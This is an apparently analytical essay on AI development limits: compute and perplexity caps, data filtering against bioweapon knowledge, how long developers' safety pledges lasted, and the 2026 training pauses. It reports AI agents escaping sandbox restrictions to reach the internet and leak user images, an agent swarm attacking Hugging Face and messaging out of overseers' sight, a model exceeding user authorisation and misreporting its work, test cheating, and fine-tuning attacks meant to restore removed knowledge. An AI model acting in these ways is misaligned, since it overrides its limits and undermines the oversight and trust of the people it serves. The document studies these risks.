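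*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only as long as there is enough computation to use them. Capability under a fixed cap would then eventually stop rising. But the paper also points out that researchers facing a lasting limit might focus on algorithms for small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

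The slowest rate in the table probably doesn't apply to a cap of 10^25 operations. Gundlach and colleagues' smallest comparisons used around 10^15 or 10^16 operations, at least a billion times fewer, and their largest networks had only 29 million weights. A cap of 10^25 would leave developers plenty of room to benefit from scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also looked for gains that grow with scale and found that these contributed very little.

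Mertens and colleagues found that the computation a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold in about two years. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. But at the frontier, computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. A cap would therefore hold back the best models while models that need less computation kept improving under it.

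Some of those cheap models improve through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger, more expensive one. *GATE* (2025) explains that techniques like this reduce the cost of existing capabilities more than they extend what AI can do. If a cap applied to every developer, small models would have no larger model to learn from and might improve more slowly than they have so far. A company that capped only its own models could still train them on the outputs of its rivals' published models.

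### When developers chose smaller models

OpenAI itself has passed up a larger model. Each major GPT release had used roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, so GPT-5 should have needed about 10^27 operations. Instead, OpenAI used less for pretraining than it had for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

OpenAI had a practical reason. You, of Epoch AI, estimates that it owned about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for about three months, to train a model that large. It also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. GPT-4.5 had disappointed many people, and reinforcement learning could improve performance with less compute. You and his colleagues expected OpenAI to return to larger pretraining runs with GPT-6.

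OpenAI later published figures that show how little its pretraining had improved in the meantime. They use log-perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which is like choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-5.2 differed little from GPT-4, almost three years later. Over much the same period, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete rose from minutes to hours. A developer that had capped its pretraining in 2023 would have lost little by late 2025, provided it had used reinforcement learning.

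It would have lost much more in 2026, when OpenAI's log-perplexity fell steeply. A model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI attributes the fall mostly to long-term investment in research and computation. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though thezvi doubts this.

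Some useful systems don't need to be large. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) studies the effect of extra medical training on models from the Qwen family. On one measure, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gained 63 percentage points for every 10^20 operations and the largest gained five, but the larger models reached higher final scores. A small model may therefore be the better purchase for a hospital with one well-defined task, while a company that wants to sell one assistant for every task has to consider the higher scores that larger models can reach.

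*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that caps would lead companies to make small systems better and more specialised. It suggests splitting a limited budget evenly between general training and a narrow range of skills. This would probably support a large industry, but a company would still be tempted to exceed the cap and sell systems that are both broad and skilled.

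### A limit on prediction instead of computation

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a cap that better algorithms would not weaken so easily. He published it on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on log-perplexity, and to stay within each limit until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' reasoning. He expects new and unpredictable capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

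If a company finds a way to get the same predictions from a tenth of the computation, it can train a much better model under a cap on operations. If the limit is on log-perplexity instead, the company reaches it with a tenth of the computation and has to stop there. A developer can also measure log-perplexity during training, so it could stop a run as the model approached the limit.

The main weakness is that log-perplexity covers only pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason before it answers greatly improves its abilities without lowering its log-perplexity. OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 would hardly have changed the measure. A company at the limit could put all its money into agentic reinforcement learning, where much of the recent misbehaviour has appeared.

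Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different data. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code. Microsoft could report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, only because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date.

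### Removing dangerous biology before training

Filtering training data limits what a model learns without limiting its size. In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without text related to biological threats.

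The filter worked in two stages. A simple program first searched each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these words and went straight into the training data. A small language model then checked whether the rest concerned dangerous biology. The researchers also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining text.

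The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on questions about dangerous biology that came without answer choices. They showed no loss in general knowledge or common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of scientific text they had removed. This attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, but the filtered models still resisted it after 10,000 training steps. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps. Further training on harmless data, which can destroy a model's refusals, did not restore the knowledge either.

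The filter did not stop the models from answering well when the researchers gave them a scientific abstract that contained the answer, because a filtered model can still read and reason. Adding another safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, made the models much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied text.

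This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The researchers suggest that the company could give trusted users, such as vaccine scientists, access to a database of the missing material and withhold it from everyone else. The filter would then be less of a hindrance to the customers most likely to notice it.

These models were small, each taking about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, less than 1/400 of the EU threshold. The tests measured knowledge of facts rather than the ability to make a weapon. A far larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its training data.

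Developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data. When *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, none of them had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has kept this restriction or relaxed it.

### The demand for more text

If training text should grow in proportion to the number of weights, a developer whose computation grows fivefold a year needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. This gives companies a reason to use sources they did not use before. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans to let it train on their chats, which it had not previously done by default. The setting was on unless users turned it off, and if they agreed, Anthropic could keep their chats for up to five years. Business accounts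 were exempt. Cursor goes further by training its coding agent live.

A developer that trains on chats can still filter them, but dangerous material is harder to recognise in a conversation than in a scientific paper. A virologist who asks a chatbot why an experiment keeps failing may reveal practical knowledge that no paper contains, while using few of the words on a filter's keyword list.

Text written by other models creates a similar problem, because an unfiltered model that writes training text for a filtered one can restore what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* reports that training filtered models on false information about biological threats, which was meant to strengthen the filter, often raised their scores on the dangerous questions instead. The paper suggests that text which merely sounded like biology may have helped the models guess.

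Developers also have a commercial reason to filter. They already select text for quality because better data makes training more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claim that one carefully selected collection gave a tenfold gain, although most older collections were within a factor of three of each other. A company that already sorts its text for quality can add a check for dangerous material at little extra cost.

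### A filter works only on what a model reads before release

An agent with web search can look up much of what a filter removed. This recreates the condition under which the *Deep Ignorance* models failed. The researchers reply that when a search is this easy, a person could do it without the model. That reply is less reassuring for an agent that can find and combine 50 papers than for one that looks up a single fact. Lasting memory makes the problem worse, because the agent can find the material once and reload it into its context window in later sessions.

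Changing the weights after release would weaken the filter more directly. The filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of relevant text, but nobody tested them on more. If a model learned from a billion tokens of use every five hours, and one token in a thousand concerned the forbidden subject, it would pass 305 million relevant tokens in about nine weeks. A developer could filter this stream too, but would have to catch fragments spread over thousands of conversations.

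In the 2026 survey of AI safety researchers, one respondent thought filtering training data was already less important because so many agents can search for information. Two others thought it would still help, because the text a model is first trained on shapes its concepts and tendencies. They may all be right, since filtering can influence how a model behaves even if the model can look up what was removed.

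### A day's delay or seven months a year

At the growth rates used earlier, adding 0.83% to the cost of training delays a developer by about a day. Filtering could cause a longer delay if text were scarce. A developer that used the strict filter and could not replace the 8% of documents it removed would lose the equivalent of just under six weeks' growth in text. This is an upper limit, because the two-stage filter keeps more text and a developer can repeat some of what remains.

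A company that capped its own training runs would lose far more ground. Better algorithms might still triple its effective compute each year, while a rival's grew 15-fold. Each year, the company would make only about five months' progress at the rival's pace and fall another seven months behind, so a four-month lead would disappear in about seven months. It would fall behind faster if Gundlach and colleagues are right that small runs gain less from new algorithms.

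A cap on scale removes useful abilities along with dangerous ones, whereas filtering the training data can remove knowledge of pathogens and leave a model's programming skills intact. A developer can therefore filter and stay competitive even if its rivals don't. A cap doesn't put any company behind its competitors if it applies to all of them, so Aguirre, Barnett and Pachocki each propose a shared limit.

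## How long have earlier restrictions lasted?

In the 2023 thread on safer design, one comment quoted a forecast by Yo Shavit that people can now check. Shavit wanted more discussion of the design principles that give people confidence in an AI system, such as the developer always erasing the system's context and humans reviewing almost everything it reads and writes. He thought such principles would probably disappear unless people made them central to their demands.

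Erasing context was the first restriction that developers dropped. OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, six months after the thread, and lasting memory is now a standard feature of the leading chatbots.

Human review lasted while most AI systems were chatbots, because users read nearly everything a chatbot writes. It ended with agents, because an agent's record of one long task can run to 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need five hours to get through it. If the task would have taken that person an eight-hour day, that is more than half the time saved.

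Shavit was particularly worried that two mostly aligned systems might talk for three hours and then send commands to outside servers without anyone reading the full transcript. The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents communicated through their own message board, was close to this scenario but on a far larger scale.

So he was right about both principles, but no developer had promised to keep either of them. Early chatbots had no memory of their users because nobody had built one. They also couldn't search the web. OpenAI had never presented this as a precaution, and it announced a browsing tool for ChatGPT less than four months after the chatbot's launch. Limits that a developer stated publicly, and later kept or relaxed on a known date, are a fairer test of how long restrictions last.

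### Nine restrictions with known dates

Five of the nine restrictions below come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's plan for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level, or ASL, a scale modelled loosely on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023. ASL-3 adds tighter security and stronger barriers to misuse, for models that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic reserved ASL-4 for even more dangerous models. Most of the dates for these five restrictions come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

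| Restriction | Stated | Relaxed | Months | Developer's reason for relaxing it | Probable price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 model | Feb 2019 | Nov 2019 | 9 | No strong evidence of misuse | Very low, since GPT-2 was not a product |
| OpenAI publishes no new language model's weights | June 2020 | Aug 2025 | 62 | Wider access for developers | Negative, since it sold access instead |
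| Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities every three months | Sept 2023 | Oct 2024 | 13 | The schedule led to rushed tests | Staff time |
| Anthropic defines ASL-4 tests before training ASL-3 models | Sept 2023 | March 2025 | 18 | Unnecessary complexity | Research time, and a delay if the tests were late |
| Anthropic does not train on consumers' chats by default | June 2024 | Aug 2025 | 14 | Better safeguards and more capable models | Lost training data |
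| Anthropic protects ASL-3 weights from most sophisticated insiders | Oct 2024 | May 2025 | 7 | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Expensive security work |
| Anthropic pauses if its safeguards fall behind | Sept 2023 | Feb 2026 | 29 | Rivals would not pause | Nothing until a pause, then possibly many months |
| OpenAI does not train against the chain of thought | Sept 2024 | Still in force in June 2026 | At least 21 | None | Probably low |
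| Anthropic keeps ASL-3 protections on its relevant models | May 2025 | Still in force in May 2026 | At least 12 | None | "Reasonable", by its own account |

Some of these restrictions limit how a company tests or releases a model rather than how it builds one, so they are only rough guides to the five on ghostwheel's list. The rule on consumers' chats also protected privacy more than safety.

### GPT-2: nine months, then five years

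OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 14 February 2019, but at first published only a much smaller version. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI had planned a staged release, so ending the restriction broke no promise. By then the restriction also protected very little, because in August two graduate students had published their own model of the same size. They estimated that anyone could repeat their work with about $50,000 of computing. Withholding a model delays access only until someone else builds an equivalent, which took six months in this case.

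When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in June 2020, it withheld the weights and sold access to the model. It said this would help pay for research and let it cut off customers who misused the model. OpenAI published no new language model's weights until August 2025, and it still withholds those of its strongest models. Much the same restriction had lasted nine months for GPT-2, when it earned OpenAI nothing, but it lasted about five years once it protected a product. GPT-3 was also more capable and much harder to copy, so money may not explain the whole difference.

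### Tay: a restriction that failure strengthened

Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay without a restriction and imposed one within a day. The launch was on Twitter on 23 March 2016, for Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported at the time that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person. AI companies now compete to offer both features.

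According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company built a lot of filtering into its chatbot Tay, ran studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested it under many conditions. Microsoft also had encouraging experience from China, where some 40 million people were using its chatbot XiaoIce. But in Tay's first 24 hours online, a group of users coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness Microsoft had overlooked.

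IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay posted racist, sexist and xenophobic slurs, and that Microsoft took it down within 24 hours of its launch. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised two days after the launch and said Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay never came back, apart from a brief, accidental reappearance the following week.

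The Tay episode is weaker evidence against letting AI systems learn continually from the public than people often claim. Microsoft did not say what the weakness was, but journalists found that many of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. After the episode, Lee wrote that developers need to refine AI with many people, often in public forums, and should do so cautiously. Tay also had little to do with the freeze on weights in later models, which has mostly technical causes.

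Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot is better evidence about what makes a company act quickly than about how long restrictions last. The failure was public and tied to Microsoft's name, and withdrawing the chatbot cost the company almost nothing. Fortune noted at the time that such chatbots were research projects that might never become products worth selling. OpenAI was just as quick to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, but it kept using the ratings behind the problem because they were valuable to a major product.

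### What Anthropic promised, and what it promises now

Anthropic's pledge to pause was the most ambitious restriction in the table. In the first version of its policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic aimed to prevent catastrophes that would cause thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

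Anthropic publicly emphasized this pledge. When it announced the policy, the company acknowledged that its system implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models if safety procedures fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to a British government proposal, calls the pledge perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. In March 2025, the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks acceptable.

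Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay a model in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Its working test is whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

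Neither condition would be easy to meet. The leading American developers were so evenly matched in spring 2026 that none could have had clear evidence of a significant lead, and the other condition fails if a single competitor is careless.

In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). That is true of any company, and it gives outsiders nothing to hold Anthropic to. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four new versions since February, so the current wording may not last long either.

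### Why Anthropic changed its mind

Anthropic (2026) says that its old policy assumed clearer tests than anyone had managed to build. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models tend to arrive before such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence persuades few people.

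Anthropic also blames the American government's move towards promoting competitiveness, and says that some of the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody can currently secure a model's weights against the most capable state attackers.

These reasons all involve competition. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Futurism reports. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman follows the same logic.

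If better security had taken a year to build, a company that paused for it would have fallen roughly a year behind rivals that had been within a few months of it. Anthropic had not suffered any such loss, but expecting one was enough for it to end the pledge. It admits in version 3.0 that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and less careful ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen".

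### Broken promise or honest correction?

Critics and defenders disagree about how firm the pledge ever was. Williams and Freund trace the history of its escape clause in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. In October 2024 it widened the clause to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. By that reading, the nearly unconditional pledge lasted 13 months instead of 29.

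Williams and Freund still think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. They also regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent. Governments would notice if a leading company stopped work because it considered its own models too dangerous, but would give much less attention to a report in which the company called the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and some may now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return.

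Critics can also point to the timing. Under the old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write a detailed case explaining how it had reduced the risks. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy raised the threshold and dropped the requirement for a detailed case. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, without being sure that it had to.

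Defenders point out that Anthropic weakened only its promises about the future and kept every protection it already had. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including models used only internally if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not follow.

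That is a good defence of announcing the change early but a poor defence of the original pledge, because the emergency clause in the first version shows that Anthropic was already thinking about reckless rivals. A promise to pause only if others do is much weaker than the one Anthropic advertised for more than two years, and people who relied on the stronger promise have a fair complaint.

### What nine cases can show

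The seven restrictions that developers relaxed lasted a median of 14 months. This excludes the two still in force, which could last for many more years. Researchers who study patient survival have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and they count each patient only for as long as the trial followed them.

Applied here, the method starts with all nine restrictions. Whenever one lapses, it multiplies the running total by the share of those still under observation that survived. The estimated share lasting more than 18 months is

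8/9 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.39

The third fraction has a denominator of six because two restrictions had lapsed by month 13 and the record of Anthropic's ASL-3 protections covers only 12 months. Without the last fraction, the result is 0.52, still above one half, so the estimated median is 18 months.

That number is unreliable because people notice broken promises more than kept ones, so a list compiled with hindsight is too pessimistic. Adding four restrictions that had each held for three years would raise the median to 29 months. Six of the nine cases also come from Anthropic, partly because it publishes a log of its changes. A company that made no promises, or changed them without saying so, would look better in this table.

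The timing of the lapses is more informative than how long the restrictions lasted. Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 tests in March 2025, two months before it first activated ASL-3 protections. It excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in the month the standard came into use. Until then, these promises had placed little burden on the company. The pledge to pause lasted 29 months, but it also placed no burden on the company while safeguards kept up, so its duration is weak evidence of how much pressure it could have withstood.

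The ASL-3 protections are the best evidence that a restriction can last under pressure. Anthropic activated them in May 2025 without proof that the risk was high, because it could no longer rule out that its models would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It has promised to maintain or improve them whatever its competitors do. It found the burden reasonable, and the competitive disadvantage has shrunk since some other companies introduced similar filters against biological weapons. OpenAI's refusal to train against the chain of thought has lasted longer, and it also benefits the developer, which needs readable reasoning to find out why a model misbehaved.

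Some of the changes did little harm or may even have improved safety. Anthropic moved from testing every three months to every six after reviewing its own work. The latest round had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step. The company also retests a model when its effective compute has grown fourfold. At the 15-fold annual growth assumed earlier, that takes about six months, so the longer interval may make little practical difference.

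The argument for excluding insiders is reasonable for biological weapons, where Anthropic worries that many people might use an unguarded model. It thinks this is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft by one of the few employees who could steal the model. The argument is less convincing for a model that a hostile government would want to steal.

The freeze on weights is not in the table, although it has lasted longer than most of the restrictions there. The leading developers practise it, but none appears to have publicly promised to continue, so they could end it without breaking a commitment or having to explain why.

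## What makes restrictions hold, or brings them back?

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, largely because it did not expect its rivals to pause too. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both slowed down anyway, without a law requiring it or an agreement between them. OpenAI twice stopped training its best models, and Anthropic postponed its next one. Both also adopted new restrictions. The delays were short and most followed a public failure, so the events of 2026 are better evidence of how restrictions come back than of how long they last.

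### OpenAI's two pauses

The first pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said in August that it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to secure and test the environments in which models practise. Its largest planned runs were still on hold when Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) appeared on 18 August. The biggest one went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

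On 20 September OpenAI found that another agent had escaped its restrictions. While practising search tasks, it had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to reach a public chatbot, and users' images leaked as a result, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It then set teams of agents to attack its defences, and they found unknown flaws in open-source software, routes to the live internet and ways to pass messages between supposedly isolated systems. OpenAI made repairs and resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI announced this on 23 October.

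OpenAI has ended the pause but now trains its frontier models without internet access, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. Agents practise browsing on stored copies of web pages instead. They presumably learn less about interactive sites, but they can still learn to search and read, so OpenAI keeps much of the benefit of live browsing.

OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In late September it said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised, or at telling them what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out instead, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep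 professional work and cost less than a third as much to run. Customers got this improved flagship between two and a half and seven weeks later than OpenAI had planned, and probably lost very little by waiting.

It is less clear that OpenAI fixed the fault. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated very rarely on Gray Swan's test, which is encouraging, but a model that doesn't cheat can still exceed its instructions.

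OpenAI has not said how much the pauses set it back, but it has estimated how much computation one lasting safeguard needs. Automated monitoring of its most capable models takes about 20% as much computation as the models themselves, according to Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Even if this raised all of OpenAI's computing needs by a fifth, the company would fall only about 25 days behind at the 15-fold annual growth assumed earlier.

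### Anthropic postpones its next model

Dario Amodei rejected slowing down AI development when campaigners proposed it in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet.

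According to NDTV Profit, he wants developers to use the time to fix weaknesses in their own operations, improve alignment, learn to see what happens inside models and build tests that a powerful model can't evade.

Anthropic had already announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced a larger delay. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues, and that Anthropic will postpone the run again if it isn't satisfied in January. The company has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, is moving more than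 100 others, and is revising its training environments and pretraining data.

No incident prompted this delay, according to Amodei, whom La Nación quotes as saying that there was not even a credible concern that one had occurred. That makes it unusual among the slowdowns of 2026:

| Developer | What it stopped or postponed | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Announced 18 August | Two weeks |
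| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least six weeks |

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. By the delay formula, a restriction that raises a developer's computing needs by 37% would also set it back six weeks. The real loss may be smaller, since Anthropic's researchers can improve the training method while they wait.

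Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Nobody outside the company saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to start. Anthropic's essay also appeared 11 days after its shares began trading. Scientific American reported that sceptics had noticed similar timing in June, when Anthropic called for the option of a pause a few days after confidentially filing to go public.

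But Tech Trenches, the same critic, also found the best evidence that the delay was real. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. It also described safety work as a risk that could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The filing also weakens the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay to impress the public after the listing, although the company may well have chosen when to publicise it.

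### What rivals did meanwhile

Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. The releases show that two of the leading companies could slow down without Google following. Google had probably started work on these models before its rivals paused, so it wasn't necessarily taking advantage of the pause.

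Anthropic and OpenAI also kept selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic is now withholding general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, but this did not affect the models already on sale.

Hours after the second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for evolving limits on how far AI exceeds human intelligence, and for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and cite the September pause as one that hurt the company competitively. They do not say who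 would enforce the limits.

This is the problem in the race model, in which teams cut safety because they expect others to. The 2026 pauses suggest that the leading companies can tolerate a delay of several weeks even if their rivals don't pause. None has yet accepted a delay as long as the gap between itself and its closest rivals.

### How much of the research does AI already do?

Amodei's main worry in both essays is that AI systems will build their own successors. The original form of the restriction against this was that a system should play no part in improving itself, and developers have already given that up.

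Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September the company reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Also in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke in September of early signs of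 recursive self-improvement at the company.

These figures measure different things, and the companies produced all of them. The share of code written by models is a poor measure of their contribution to research, because a model can write thousands of lines to test a person's idea. The 26% figure depends on what counts as leading, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If the figure is right, and Claude does that 26% of the work instantly while the other 74% takes as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), which is well short of an explosion. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. METR's redacted study suggested that AI might be doubling Anthropic's pace.

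Evidence on how well AI can do research is mixed. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. The project covered only one problem, which had a score that a model could work to raise, and the comparison included only two people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. At OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

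So people still matter to the research, and the remaining restriction is that AI must not do it without them. Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement dangerous and ill-advised for any company. OpenAI's aims have also become more modest in one respect. In October 2025 it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but in a June 2026 post it described AI doing a significant part of its research "in tandem" with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out, however, that the same post still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three core goals.

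"Not without people" is a much weaker restriction than "no part", and harder to define. A company could claim to meet it even if one engineer approved a thousand changes a day. The test proposed near the start, whether a person checks each change before it takes effect, would at least rule out approving changes afterwards.

### Waiting before a model works on its successor

Amodei wants developers to wait before using a new frontier model in research meant to make future models more capable, so that people have time to study the new model. In what it calls a trial, Anthropic now waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it may still use the model for safety and security research once it considers the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are substantially more capable, and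 to let a qualified agency extend it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from accelerating out of control.

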